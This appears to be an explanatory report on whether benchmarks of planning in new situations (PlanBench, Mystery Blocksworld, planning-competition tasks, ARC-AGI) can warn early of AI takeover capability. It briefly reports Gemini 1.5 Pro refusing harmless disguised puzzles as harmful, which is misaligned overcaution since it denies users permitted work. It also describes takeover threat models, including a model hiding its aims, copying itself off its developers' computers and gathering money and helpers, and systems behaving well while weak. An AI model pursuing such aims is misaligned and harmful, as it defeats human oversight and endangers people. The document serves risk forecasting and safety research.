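# Tests of planning in new situations as early warnings of AI takeover capability

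## Why planning in new situations matters to takeover scenarios

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems, instead of people, come to hold decisive power over the world. Researchers disagree about whether this is possible, how it would unfold and how much warning people would get. They usually picture it as either sudden or gradual. In a sudden takeover, AI systems quickly seize power through a plan that people do not see coming. In a gradual takeover, people lose control step by step as more decisions pass to AI systems, without any single decisive plan.

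The systems in question are mostly large language models. Developers train these neural networks on vast amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment, then train them further to answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. Newer versions, known as reasoning models, write long intermediate text before they answer. Whether any of them can plan is disputed. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) describes two camps. One holds that a system producing text one fragment after another cannot do the searching and backtracking that planning requires. The other points to how well reasoning models do at competitive programming, mathematics and strategy games.

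In this dispute, planning means finding a sequence of allowed actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. A planner can sometimes do this by remembering a sequence that worked before. Otherwise it needs a world model, an internal representation that predicts how actions change a situation. *World Reasoning Arena* (2026) gives the usual formal version, a function f that takes a state s and an action a and returns the next state, s′ = f(s, a). By applying f repeatedly, a planner can predict where different sequences of actions would lead and pick one that reaches the goal. Predicting the results of actions before taking them is called counterfactual simulation. Planning is novel when the planner did not encounter the rules, the goal or the means of reaching it in training.

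### The sceptical argument

Some sceptics about AI risk think that sudden takeover is out of reach for language models. Their reasoning runs as follows.

1. Language models act from patterns they learned in training.
2. A plan without precedent fits no learned pattern, so the planner has to simulate the consequences of actions that nobody has tried.
3. A sudden takeover would be a plan without precedent.
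4. A model that cannot simulate consequences therefore cannot carry out a sudden takeover.

If this is right, tests of novel planning should show the missing ability arriving before the danger does.

The best-known defender of the first step in the sceptical argument is Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) described what language models do as "universal approximate retrieval", meaning that they rebuild a plausible continuation word by word from an approximate memory of the web. He argued that planning requires knowing what each action requires and changes, and assembling that knowledge into a plan whose steps do not interfere with one another. He granted that models are good at the knowledge but denied that they can do the assembly. His group had found that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model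 in 2023, did far worse on planning problems once they disguised the names in them, and they joked that anyone could stop a rogue GPT-4 by giving it a simple planning problem.

Reasoning models have since partly changed Kambhampati's view. *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam, 2025) called them clearly better at simple planning problems and attributed the improvement to training in which the model proposes many solutions, an automatic checker picks out the correct ones, and the model becomes likelier to produce similar text. The paper described this as "iteratively compiling reasoning into retrieval" and left open whether the new models had got beyond retrieval altogether. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Kambhampati still held to approximate retrieval as a working hypothesis in July 2026, placing the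 models between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. In the same article, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI answered that it is more productive to talk about what the models can do. Bubeck has a point about takeover, since a plan that works is dangerous whatever produced it. But the mechanism still matters for forecasting, because models that retrieve should fail as tasks move away from their training data, while models that simulate need not.

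Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcome of their actions. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him calling this "a very bad way to produce an action". He told Gamble in *AI for the Real World* that language models are "completely incapable" of such prediction, except in coding and mathematics, where most of the work is manipulating symbols. That exception matters because much of any sudden takeover would happen inside computers. LeCun bases his view on how the systems are built and what data they learn from. He also has a stake in the answer, because his company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build an alternative. Gamble's firm is one of its investors.

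François Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles and games are a series of tests based on the same suspicion. When he launched the third test in March 2026, he said that models are "reliant on memorization and retrieval" and so are lost in a game unlike any they have played, whereas a person would experiment and build a causal model of it (*A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*, Fast Company Middle East). On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024, he had said he would change his mind if he saw a critical mass of cases in which a model adapts on the fly to a task that is truly novel relative to its training data.

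Such cases have become more common, and models now score at or near the maximum on several tests built around novelty. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the field's most persistent critics, has also shifted his position. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) accepted that OpenAI's newest model builds symbolic world models "to some unknown extent" and named the robustness of that ability as the key question. The claim that language models have no world models at all has therefore lost ground even among sceptics, and the remaining dispute is about how far the ability extends.

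Sceptics on internet forums about AI risk conclude that a system that cannot cope with novelty cannot do a manager's or a journalist's job, let alone outwit humanity. The weak point in this argument is its assumption that a takeover would be without precedent. No AI system has taken over the world, but fraud, hacking, bribery and coups are well documented, and language models have been trained on accounts of them. A takeover could therefore consist almost entirely of familiar steps, even if the whole were new. In terms of Kambhampati's division of planning, models would already have abundant knowledge of these steps, and the new task would be to combine them so that one step does not ruin the next.

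A language model can also be run with ordinary software that guides and checks its output. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that the best systems often work because of such software. It can easily check whether a program runs or crashes, but it can't check in advance whether governments would fall for a deception. It would therefore help with the technical parts of a takeover and much less with the strategy.

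### A sudden and a gradual scenario

How much novel planning a takeover requires depends on the scenario. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe a sudden takeover in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A fictional company trains a model named Sable, which develops its own aims and hides them. Sable copies itself onto computers outside the company's control, gathers money and human helpers, and causes the release of an engineered virus. The survivors rely increasingly on AI to keep society running, until Sable no longer needs them.

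Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, describes a slower scenario in his 2019 essay "What failure looks like". In its first half, AI systems become very good at improving what people can measure, such as profits or reported crime, while what people actually care about is gradually lost. As the systems run more of the economy, people lose the ability to notice and correct this. In the second half, training happens to favour systems that seek influence, because seeking influence often helps them score well. These systems behave well while they are weak. Then a crisis, perhaps a war or a natural disaster, sets off a cascade of failures from which people cannot recover. The collapse can be abrupt, but it does not require anyone to have planned it.

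| Scenario | Step | Nearest precedent | Novel planning needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | Hide its aims from its developers | Fraud, espionage | Little |
| Sable | Copy itself to outside computers | Theft of software | Some, since the defences are new |
| Sable | Gather money and helpers | Business, online crime | Little |
| Sable | Bring about the release of a new virus | Laboratory research | Much |
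| Sable | Foresee how a stricken world will react, and come out in control | None | Nearly all of it |
| "What failure looks like" | Pursue measurable targets at the cost of real ones | Bureaucratic and sales targets | None |
| "What failure looks like" | Behave well while weak | Careerism | Little |
| "What failure looks like" | Fail together in a crisis | Financial crashes, blackouts | Little, since no shared plan is needed |

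The entries in the last column are rough judgements. Someone who thinks virus design is mostly routine laboratory technique would lower one of them, but the contrast between the scenarios would remain. Sable's success depends on a few steps that nobody has ever taken, whereas Christiano's systems mostly do familiar jobs well. So even if the sceptical argument is sound, it is no reason to worry less about gradual takeover, and neither is a low score on a test of novel planning.

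### Degrees of novelty

"Novel" can describe a wide range of situations, and much of the disagreement over test results arises because people have different ones in mind. Cooking dinner can illustrate this range.

1. A new instance of a known problem. A cook who often makes a three-course dinner for four has to make it for nine, with one oven. The numbers and the timing change, and the method carries over.
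2. New names. Someone has replaced every word on the recipe cards with nonsense, so that the cook must "florp" the "zib" before "draning" it, and a key explains what each operation requires and does. The logic of the dinner is exactly as before. Researchers call this kind of disguise obfuscation, and it hurts a cook who works from memory far more than one who works from the key.
3. New rules. In this kitchen the oven cuts out whenever a burner is on, and pans keep cooking for ten minutes after they leave the heat. Old habits now spoil the food, and the cook has to work out a fresh order of steps.
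4. An unstated goal. The cook walks into a strange kitchen where guests are waiting and nobody explains what would please them. The cook has to try things, watch faces and infer what counts as success.
5. No precedent at all. The cook has to feed the first crew to live on Mars, from whatever grows there. There is no recipe, and nobody alive has done it.

A situation's novelty is separate from its difficulty. Cooking a banquet for a thousand people is a new instance of a known problem, but it may defeat a cook who copes well with an unfamiliar oven. A planner in an unprecedented situation has no finished plan to copy but may still have plenty of relevant knowledge. A cook on Mars could use much of what they know about heat, salt and hunger, and *World Reasoning Arena* gives the similar example of a scuba diver who uses experience under water to get used to walking on the moon.

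### Five demands on a planner

Novelty is only part of what makes a sudden takeover hard. A planner attempting one would face five demands at once:

1. No precedent. Nobody has a worked example of the whole plan.
2. Opponents who react. The next state depends on what other people do as well as on the planner's own action, so the world model becomes s′ = f(s, a, b), where b is the opponents' move. They choose b partly by guessing what the planner is up to.
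3. Hidden information. The planner does not know which computers the defenders are watching, who has become suspicious or what governments hold in reserve. It has to choose actions that work across many possible states.
4. No practice run. Models learn games and programming through huge numbers of attempts with feedback. A failed takeover attempt, if people notice it, puts them on guard and may get the system shut down.
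5. Long duration. The plan has to hold together over weeks or years, while conditions change.

This list is the report's own standard for comparing tests. Each demand makes the others harder to meet. Suppose a plan has 50 steps, each with a 95% chance of success, and a single failure ruins it. The chance that the whole plan works is 0.95 to the 50th power, or about 8%. At 99% per step, it rises to about 61%. A planner that can spot and repair its mistakes would succeed much more often, but opponents and hidden information make mistakes hard to spot and repair. The fourth demand may be less strict than it sounds, because a system could rehearse the parts of a plan separately, and a failed attempt that looks like ordinary crime might alert nobody.

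"Model evaluation for extreme risks", a 2023 paper by Toby Shevlane and colleagues, proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities before releasing them. It listed nine, including long-horizon planning. The others were hacking, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, acquiring weapons, building new AI systems, awareness of the model's own situation, and spreading copies of itself. The paper's description of long-horizon planning included adapting to unexpected obstacles and adversaries, carrying the skill over to new settings, and not relying heavily on trial and error. This covers every demand described above except hidden information.

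### What makes a good warning sign

A useful warning sign appears before the danger, seldom appears when no danger follows, and leaves people time to act. Lead time is the interval between the sign and the capability it is meant to warn of. If a test shows novel planning in March and a model capable of takeover exists by June, the lead time is three months, which is too short if tightening security or agreeing on a pause takes a year. The lead time depends partly on whether dangerous abilities arrive gradually or all at once, which researchers dispute.

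Contamination and saturation can both spoil a test as a warning. A test is contaminated when a model has seen its items, or very similar ones, beforehand. Kambhampati compares this to the old interview question about why manhole covers are round, which may once have revealed something about a candidate's reasoning but now mostly reveals who has studied lists of interview questions. Contamination raises false alarms because a model that remembers the answers can appear to be planning. A test is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between strong models. Those high scores already serve as a warning, but they cannot show whether the danger is still growing.

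If the sceptical argument is right that sudden takeover requires planning in new situations, a low score on these tests supports a stronger conclusion than a high one. A model that truly lacks the ability could not carry out such a takeover, so a low score is reassuring provided the testers gave the model a fair chance to show what it could do. A high score removes that reassurance but does not show that the model could take over. Chollet described his own tests in similar terms. In a January 2025 comment reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, he wrote that failing the first ARC-AGI test meant a near-total inability to adapt to unfamiliar situations, while passing it meant only that a system's fluid intelligence was not zero. He told Fast Company Middle East that a model able to solve the third test's games without brute force would have the ingredients of human intelligence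 "on a very small scale", because a person learns each game in minutes but learns about the world for decades.

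## PlanBench and planning problems with the names disguised

Automated planning is an older branch of AI research that builds programs to find sequences of actions. Its problems describe small artificial worlds with exact rules, so a computer can check any proposed plan, and an experimenter can rename everything in a problem without changing its logic. Kambhampati's group used both properties in 2022 when it built PlanBench, a collection of planning tests for language models. For two years, PlanBench results were some of the best evidence that language models could not plan, but results from the newest models have overturned most of that evidence.

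### Writing and checking a planning problem

A formal planning problem lists the objects in a small world, the facts that can be true of them, the actions available, the facts that are true at the start and the facts that must be true at the end. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the action is possible, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. Researchers usually write these problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL. The object types and actions belong to a part called the domain, which any number of problems can share.

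*Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) gives an example from a domain about rovers exploring a planet. Before a rover can sample soil, it must be at a location that has a soil sample, carry the right equipment and have an empty store. Afterwards, the store is full, the rover has an analysis of the soil, and the sample is gone from the ground.

The mathematics is simple, and Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *ACPBench Hard*, set it out. A state s is the set of facts that are true at some moment. An action a has three sets of facts: its preconditions pre(a), the facts it adds, add(a), and the facts it deletes, del(a). The action is allowed in s only if s contains every fact in pre(a). Taking it leads to the new state

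s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a),

which means striking out the deleted facts and writing in the added ones. This is a world model of the form s′ = f(s, a), except that the problem's author has written the whole function out in advance. A plan is a sequence of actions in which each is allowed in the state that the earlier ones produced, and whose final state contains every goal fact.

A validator is a program that checks plans against this definition. The usual one, VAL, starts from the initial state and applies the actions in turn. It rejects the plan at the first action whose preconditions do not hold, or at the end if a goal fact is missing. It accepts any plan that works, including one its programmers never thought of. Checking a plan takes only a few operations per step. Finding one can be far harder, because the number of states grows quickly with the number of blocks. Three blocks can stand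 on a table in 13 arrangements of stacks, five blocks in 501, and ten blocks in about 59 million.

### A three-block problem, plain and disguised

Those blocks belong to Blocksworld, the domain that PlanBench uses most. A hand moves blocks one at a time between a table and stacks of other blocks. *ARBOR* (2026) reprints the English rules that PlanBench gives to models, which let the hand pick up a block from the table, put down the block it holds, stack that block on another, or unstack a block from another. The hand must be empty before it takes a block, and it can only take a clear block, meaning one with nothing on top of it.

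Suppose C is on A, and B is alone on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. The shortest plan has six steps.

| Step | Action | What must be true first | Result | The same step, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | C is on A and clear; hand empty | Hand holds C; A is clear | Season (C, A) |
| 2 | Put down C | Hand holds C | All three blocks on the table | Borrow (C) |
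| 3 | Pick up B | B is on the table and clear; hand empty | Hand holds B | Forgive (B) |
| 4 | Stack B on C | Hand holds B; C is clear | B on C; A on the table | Outrun (B, C) |
| 5 | Pick up A | A is on the table and clear; hand empty | Hand holds A | Forgive (A) |
| 6 | Stack A on B | Hand holds A; B is clear | A on B, B on C | Outrun (A, B) |

Planning researchers call this the Sussman anomaly. It is awkward because completing either half of the goal first interferes with the other. A planner that first puts B on C buries A at the bottom of a stack of three and has to take B off again. If it first puts A on B, it can't move B without removing A. The shortest plan starts on one half of the goal, switches to the other, and then returns to finish the first. This is a small example of what Kambhampati said models could not do, which was to assemble steps that do not interfere with each other.

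Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal (2025), in *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?*, show a model failing from the same starting position on an easier goal, which took only two steps, picking up B and stacking it on C. Gemma 4 26B, a small open model from Google, began its plan with "pick up C". VAL rejected the plan at this first action because C was on A, and the hand can only pick up blocks from the table.

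The last column of the table shows the names replaced with unrelated words. "Pick up" has become "forgive", and the other three actions have equally unhelpful names. The facts get new names too. Suppose a clear block is now "ripe", a block on the table is "loud", a block on another block "envies" it, and an empty hand is "Tuesday". The rules still state each action's conditions and effects in full. To forgive an object, it must be ripe and loud and it must be Tuesday; afterwards none of these is true. At the start, C envies A. The goal is for A to envy B and B to envy C. A person who has never heard of Blocksworld could solve this by writing down which facts are true after each action, though most would find it tedious.

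Disguising the names doesn't affect a classical planner, which is a search program that works directly from the PDDL. The planner uses names only as labels and relies on which facts each action needs, adds and deletes, which the disguise doesn't change. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, ran a planner called Fast Downward on 600 plain problems and 600 disguised ones. It solved them all, averaging 0.12 seconds per problem in both versions. A language model that relies on remembered text about stacking blocks can do worse when the names are disguised.

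### From near-total failure to near-perfect scores

PlanBench poses eight kinds of question. The best known asks for a plan for each of 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same 600 problems with the names disguised. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), the early models GPT-3, InstructGPT and BLOOM (an open model) did poorly at producing plans even with the plain names, although most of the problems needed eight steps or fewer. A preliminary human baseline for finding the shortest plan was 70%. *PlanBench* (2022), the paper that introduced the test, called GPT-4 and InstructGPT "pretty ineffective in reasoning about actions and change" and offered the benchmark as a marker of future progress.

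Models had improved somewhat by the autumn of 2024, but only on the plain version. LLaMA 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, solved 62.6% of the plain problems, the best result among the ten conventional models that Valmeekam and colleagues listed. None of them reached 5% on Mystery Blocksworld, and most solved nothing unless the prompt included a worked example. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer the disguised problems on the grounds that a response would be harmful, presumably because of the substitute words.

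Valmeekam and colleagues then tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which solved 97.8% of the plain problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. Because the Mystery Blocksworld names had been public for two years, they also tested the model on problems disguised with random strings of characters, and it solved 37.3%. They changed the prompt format too, so the drop cannot be attributed to contamination alone. The 37.3% was still far above the zeros of earlier models.

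o1 was still unreliable. It solved 23.6% of 110 larger problems that needed at least 20 steps, even though the names were not disguised. The researchers also altered 100 problems to make their goals impossible. o1 correctly identified 27 as impossible, but for 54 it wrote a complete plan that could not work. They concluded that o1 had moved from approximate retrieval towards approximate reasoning, at a steep cost and without any guarantee of being right. The Decoder, a technology news site, quotes their verdict that the gains were "not general or robust" and reports that the tests cost nearly $1,900, while a classical planner runs on an ordinary computer for almost nothing.

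Both sides could find support in these results. The system solved half of the disguised problems, which it should not have been able to do if it only retrieved plans. But it did worse without familiar names and failed to identify some impossible goals, which should not have happened if it reliably worked out the consequences of its actions.

Later models did much better. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, results updated in 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, averaged 97% on Mystery Blocksworld without any help. It averaged between 97% and 99% on three other PlanBench sets, one of them also disguised. Openly available models improved too. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that one of them, QwQ-32B, did well under most of the disguises tried. It typically used 15,000 to 20,000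 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning to solve a disguised problem.

In tests by La Malfa and colleagues, GPT-5.4 scored only 33% on Mystery Blocksworld and averaged about 28% over the four sets, while the older and smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 77%. OpenAI's newer model is unlikely to be that much worse at planning. The settings may have allowed it too little reasoning, and the grading was imprecise. Another language model compared each plan with a reference answer, and when it repeated the grading on the same set of GPT-5.4's Mystery Blocksworld plans, the score varied by six percentage points.

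In the same experiment, GPT-5.4 also wrote each problem in PDDL, corrected its errors and passed the result to a classical planner. Together they solved every Mystery Blocksworld problem. So the model could work out the disguised rules, even where it failed to produce a plan by itself. This matters for judging risk because classical planners are free to download, and a model with access to a computer can use one.

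Size has become less of an obstacle as well. *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) compared GPT-5.2 with two classical planners on 48 deliberately complex Blocksworld problems, with plain names and a limit of five minutes per problem. GPT-5.2 solved all 48 and Fast Downward solved 13. This doesn't show that GPT-5.2 is better at search, because Blocksworld problems can be solved with almost no search by putting every block on the table and rebuilding the stacks from the bottom up. The resulting plan always works, though it is often longer than necessary. A general-purpose planner doesn't have this method built in and may have to search through a great many arrangements.

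Mystery Blocksworld can no longer serve as an early warning. In the autumn of 2024, the best score among conventional models was below 5%. By 2026 a small commercial model had nearly solved the test, so the early failures were reassuring for less than two years.

### Fresh problems, and a contest with the best planners

PlanBench's problems are small, public and old, so a near-perfect score on them could reflect contamination. The three planning researchers who published the rover example have since run a much harder test, and in 2026 they extended it to newer models. They took eight domains from a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new tasks in each, for a total of 360. The domains include stacking blocks, making sandwiches for children with allergies, running an elevator, coordinating rovers, painting floors with robots and pushing boxes around a warehouse.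 The models had one attempt at each task and no tools, so they could not write and run a search program. The prompt contained the rules in PDDL and two worked examples from other domains. VAL checked the answers.

The largest Blocksworld task had 477 blocks, and LAMA, one of the classical planners used for comparison, found plans of up to 1,194 steps in that domain. Even with a correct general method, a model has to write out every step without an illegal move. If it got each step right 99.9% of the time, it would complete a 1,194-step plan about 30% of the time.

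Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks, the best classical planner solved 234, and GPT-5 solved 205. GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in 2022, solved none. With all the names disguised, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only to 231, still close to the best planner, while GPT-5 fell to 152.

| Model | Test | Solved with plain names | Solved when disguised | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | PlanBench, 600 problems | 62.6% | 0.8% | 99% |
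| o1-preview | PlanBench, 600 problems | 97.8% | 52.8% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 360 new competition tasks | 56.9% | 42.2% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 360 new competition tasks | 68.1% | 64.2% | 6% |

The two tests differ greatly in difficulty, so only the last column can be compared between them, and only loosely. It shows how much each model depended on familiar names. The best conventional model of 2024 depended on them almost entirely. The best model in the later test hardly did, although GPT-5 still lost a quarter of its successes when the names were disguised.

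A model could solve a disguised problem from memory instead of working from the stated rules, by recognising it as Blocksworld and translating the new names back. The team found that Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised four of the eight disguised domains. If its high score depended on recognising them, it should have done much worse in the four it did not recognise.

Disguising the names did not hurt Gemini 3.1 Pro less in the domains it could recognise. With plain names, it had solved 104 tasks in the domains that it could recognise in disguise and 141 in the others. With disguised names, it solved seven fewer in each group, a drop of about 7% and 5% respectively. The difference is too small to mean anything, and it is the opposite of what we would expect if the model relied on recognising the domains. Recognition therefore cannot explain most of the score.

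A model could still be relying on other learned patterns, such as a familiar structure in a domain it can't name. Delivering packages and running an elevator, for instance, both involve loading, moving and unloading things, so a model that has practised one may apply the same habits to the other. The totals could also hide changes on individual tasks, since a net loss of seven could combine twelve losses and five gains. And although the tasks were new, all eight domains were public before the models were trained, and reasoning models may have practised on thousands of similar problems.

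Practice of that sort would still be a problem for the sceptical argument. A general method for working through unfamiliar-looking rules, learned from many examples, is in some sense a learned pattern, but it carries over to new problems. The test doesn't show how far it carries over. In terms of the cooking example, the test covers new instances and new names, but not new rules.

### Tests that models still fail

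Several studies reach much more pessimistic conclusions, though it matters a lot which models they tested. Kokel and colleagues built *ACPBench Hard* to find out where planning goes wrong. Its 1,040 questions span 13 domains and test eight component skills rather than asking for a whole plan. These skills include listing every action that is currently allowed, stating exactly what an action would change, and naming an action that can never become possible.

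The best model overall was o1-preview. It described the effects of an action correctly 89% of the time and chose a next step that led towards the goal 80% of the time. It listed all the allowed actions in only 44% of cases. When asked to find an action that could never become possible, or to say that there was none, it was right only 12% of the time, and in more than half of those cases the right answer was "none". Kokel and colleagues conclude that even the best models have "a very long way to go" before they can plan reliably.

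The paper appeared at a major machine-learning conference in 2026, but the newest of its 15 models are OpenAI's open GPT OSS models from 2025, and it did not test GPT-5 or any recent Gemini. The researchers also capped answers at 4,000 tokens for the GPT OSS models and 1,000 for most others. QwQ-32B needed many times that for a single disguised Blocksworld problem, so the cap probably lowered the reasoning models' scores. Strict scoring also lowered the results. A list of allowed actions with one item missing scored zero, and o1-preview would have scored 57% on that task with partial credit.

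*ACPBench Hard* shows that success on whole plans can hide gaps in the skills behind them. The 89% score for stating an action's effects measures a one-step world model fairly directly, because the task tests the function f(s, a) on its own. An 11% error rate per step, if uncorrected, would ruin most plans of seven or more steps, yet o1-preview solved nearly all of PlanBench's small plain problems. It may have found and repaired its own errors, or Blocksworld may have been easier for it than most of the 13 domains in *ACPBench Hard*.

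Language models also did poorly on the 8-puzzle, a sliding puzzle with eight numbered tiles and one gap in a three-by-three frame. The player has to slide the tiles into order. Any starting position can lead to 181,440 arrangements, few enough for a simple search program to explore in moments. Researchers gave the puzzle to four language models without tools, using several styles of prompt and increasingly detailed feedback on their mistakes. Feedback helped some models, but many of the successful solutions were long and roundabout. The models lost track of where the tiles were, tried illegal moves and went round in loops. In a further experiment, a separate program supplied only legal moves, and none of the models solved any puzzles.

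This last experiment is the most informative. The models still failed when illegal moves were ruled out, so losing track of the tiles cannot have been their only problem. They also couldn't tell which moves brought them closer to the goal. Blocksworld rarely requires that judgement because it can be solved with a recipe, so success there may be weaker evidence of an ability to search than it seems. But the study covers only four models, and it does not show how models that rival classical planners on competition tasks would do.

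Armony and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT 6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, between June and September 2026. They report "no clear evidence of logical derivation or state-tracking" and find that 58% of the invalid plans broke a rule at the first action. These results combine the three leading models with Gemini 3.8 Flash and four small open models that failed most of the time. The experiment was supposed to produce 16,000 plans, but the researchers excluded more than 5,000 that never arrived, arrived too late or were unreadable.

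The results depended heavily on the format of the prompt. When the larger Blocksworld problems were stated in PDDL, GPT 6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all of those that the researchers scored, and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 90%. When the problems were stated in English, without asking the model to keep track of the state, every model scored about zero. But Claude Opus 4.8 solved every three-block problem in the same English formats. A model that can solve a problem in one format evidently has the ability to plan it, so the zeros show how easily a test can miss an ability. They may be due more to how the prompts were worded or how the answers were read than to poor planning.

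Armony and colleagues also tested for retrieval. If a model builds its plans by adapting remembered ones, many of its failures should be good plans with the wrong objects or with steps out of order, and simple mechanical edits should repair them. They applied such edits to plans from 2025 and 2026 models, using a correct plan as a guide. On two-step problems, the edits raised the number of valid plans by 27.6% for the older models and 11.1% for the newer ones. On six-step problems, the gains were 13.5% for the older models and zero for the newer ones. The newer models' failures look less like remembered plans with small errors, which fits a move away from retrieval. The smaller gains could also mean that the newer models had already solved the problems where a small repair was enough.

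### What the problems leave out

Even a perfect score on these tests would demonstrate only some of the abilities a sudden takeover requires. Valmeekam and colleagues describe the tests as problems in which the planner already knows every relevant fact and possible action, so it only has to reason about what to do. Nobody has such complete knowledge of the real world. The preconditions of "stack B on C" fit on one line, but whether an AI could "persuade this official to ignore the alarm" depends on the official, the alarm and the circumstances. A planner would have to work out those conditions itself, and would get some of them wrong.

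Nothing in Blocksworld is hidden, and each action has a certain effect. The blocks stay where they are put, and no opponent takes towers apart or guesses what the planner is trying to build, so a plan that was good at the start is still good at step 1,000. Against an opponent, a long plan fixed in advance can be worthless after the opponent's first move.

A model given the exact rules of a task can rehearse its plan repeatedly in its own reasoning before it answers, and work out exactly what would happen each time. The one-attempt rule in the competition tasks therefore resembles a takeover less than it seems to, although a takeover would also allow no practice run. The model can rehearse this way only because someone has written the rules down. When nobody has, a planner must learn them by acting, and Blocksworld problems don't test this because they supply all the rules.

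## ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2: puzzles built to resist memorisation

ARC-AGI puzzles, unlike Blocksworld problems, require the solver to work out the rule from a few examples. Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first set in 2019 as a test that nobody could prepare for. Language models scored close to zero on it for years, which supported the view that they only repeat what they have learned. The best models now solve nearly all the puzzles in that set and its harder successor, and researchers argue about how they do it.

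### How a puzzle works

Each puzzle usually shows two to five pairs of coloured grids. A grid has at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver then gets a new first grid and has to produce the matching second one, including its size. The solver gets two attempts, and a single wrong cell makes an attempt fail. People see coloured squares, while language models usually get rows of digits from 0 to 9.

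*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) includes a puzzle made of pairs of grids. The first grid in each pair contains the start of a diagonal line and a red obstacle. In the second, the line continues until it touches the red, then bounces off in a new direction. The solver has to notice that the line continues and that red makes it turn, then apply both rules to a new grid.

Every puzzle has its own rule. They require no language or factual knowledge, only ideas that Chollet thought people have from birth or early childhood: small numbers, simple geometry, and the understanding that objects hold together and that some things pursue goals.

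ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format and made the rules more complicated. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, describe a puzzle in which coloured rectangles with holes serve as a key. The solver has to colour each of the other shapes to match the rectangle with the same number of holes. The key's meaning is specific to that puzzle, so the solver has to learn it while solving the puzzle.

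### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet designed the puzzles around his definition of a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account what the system already knew, how much practice it had and how far the tasks were from that practice. Under this definition, if two systems start with the same knowledge and practise for the same time, the more intelligent one becomes more skilled at tasks it did not know in advance.

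By this definition, skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A person who plays chess well must have used general abilities to learn the game, but a chess program may have none. Chollet therefore wanted a test where money and data would not help. People made the puzzles by hand, each with only a few examples, and he advised against tasks for which developers could generate new data at will.

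Chollet admitted that the puzzles might overlap enough to allow shortcuts, and that nobody had shown that scores predicted success at anything else. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) expands on the second point, objecting that the test may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. Chollet had hoped that a program able to solve the puzzles could learn a wide range of human tasks from a handful of demonstrations. He called this highly speculative and compared it to the failed hope of the 1970s that progress in chess would carry over to other abilities.

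### Public and hidden puzzles

A test of novelty depends on keeping its puzzles secret. ARC-AGI-1 has 800 public puzzles, half for practice and half for developers to test their own systems. Another 100 are private and are used to score competition entries, which run without internet access. ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet set up with Mike Knoop, can't test most commercial models that way, because they run on their developers' own computers. So in 2024 it added 100 "semi-private" puzzles, which it doesn't publish but does send to those developers' systems. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 private and 120 semi-private puzzles. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *ARC Prize 2025* that the semi-private ones could leak.

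The private set of ARC-AGI-1 had a different weakness. Organisers used the same 100 puzzles from 2020 to 2024 and gave competitors about 10,000 scores on them, each of which revealed a little about what worked on the hidden puzzles.

ARC Prize says that people can solve all of ARC-AGI-2, which is true of people as a group. ARC Prize kept only puzzles that at least two testers had solved, and testers got about two-thirds of their attempts right. A model that gets 90% therefore scores well above the average tester.

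### From 0% to 98.5%

The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved 20% of the private puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations until one fit the examples. All the entries combined solved 49%, mostly by similar brute-force search, so about half the puzzles could be solved by a method that needs little intelligence.

Language models did worse. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, although developers had made models vastly larger in between. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%. It reached 87.5% when it generated 1,024 tries at each puzzle instead of six. ARC Prize later estimated that the longer run cost about $4,560 per puzzle, compared with about $5 to pay a person.

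| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | – |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | – |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, longer run | 87.5% | – |
| May 2025 | o3 as released, medium setting | 53.0% | 3.0% |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | – | 31% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% | 89.2% |
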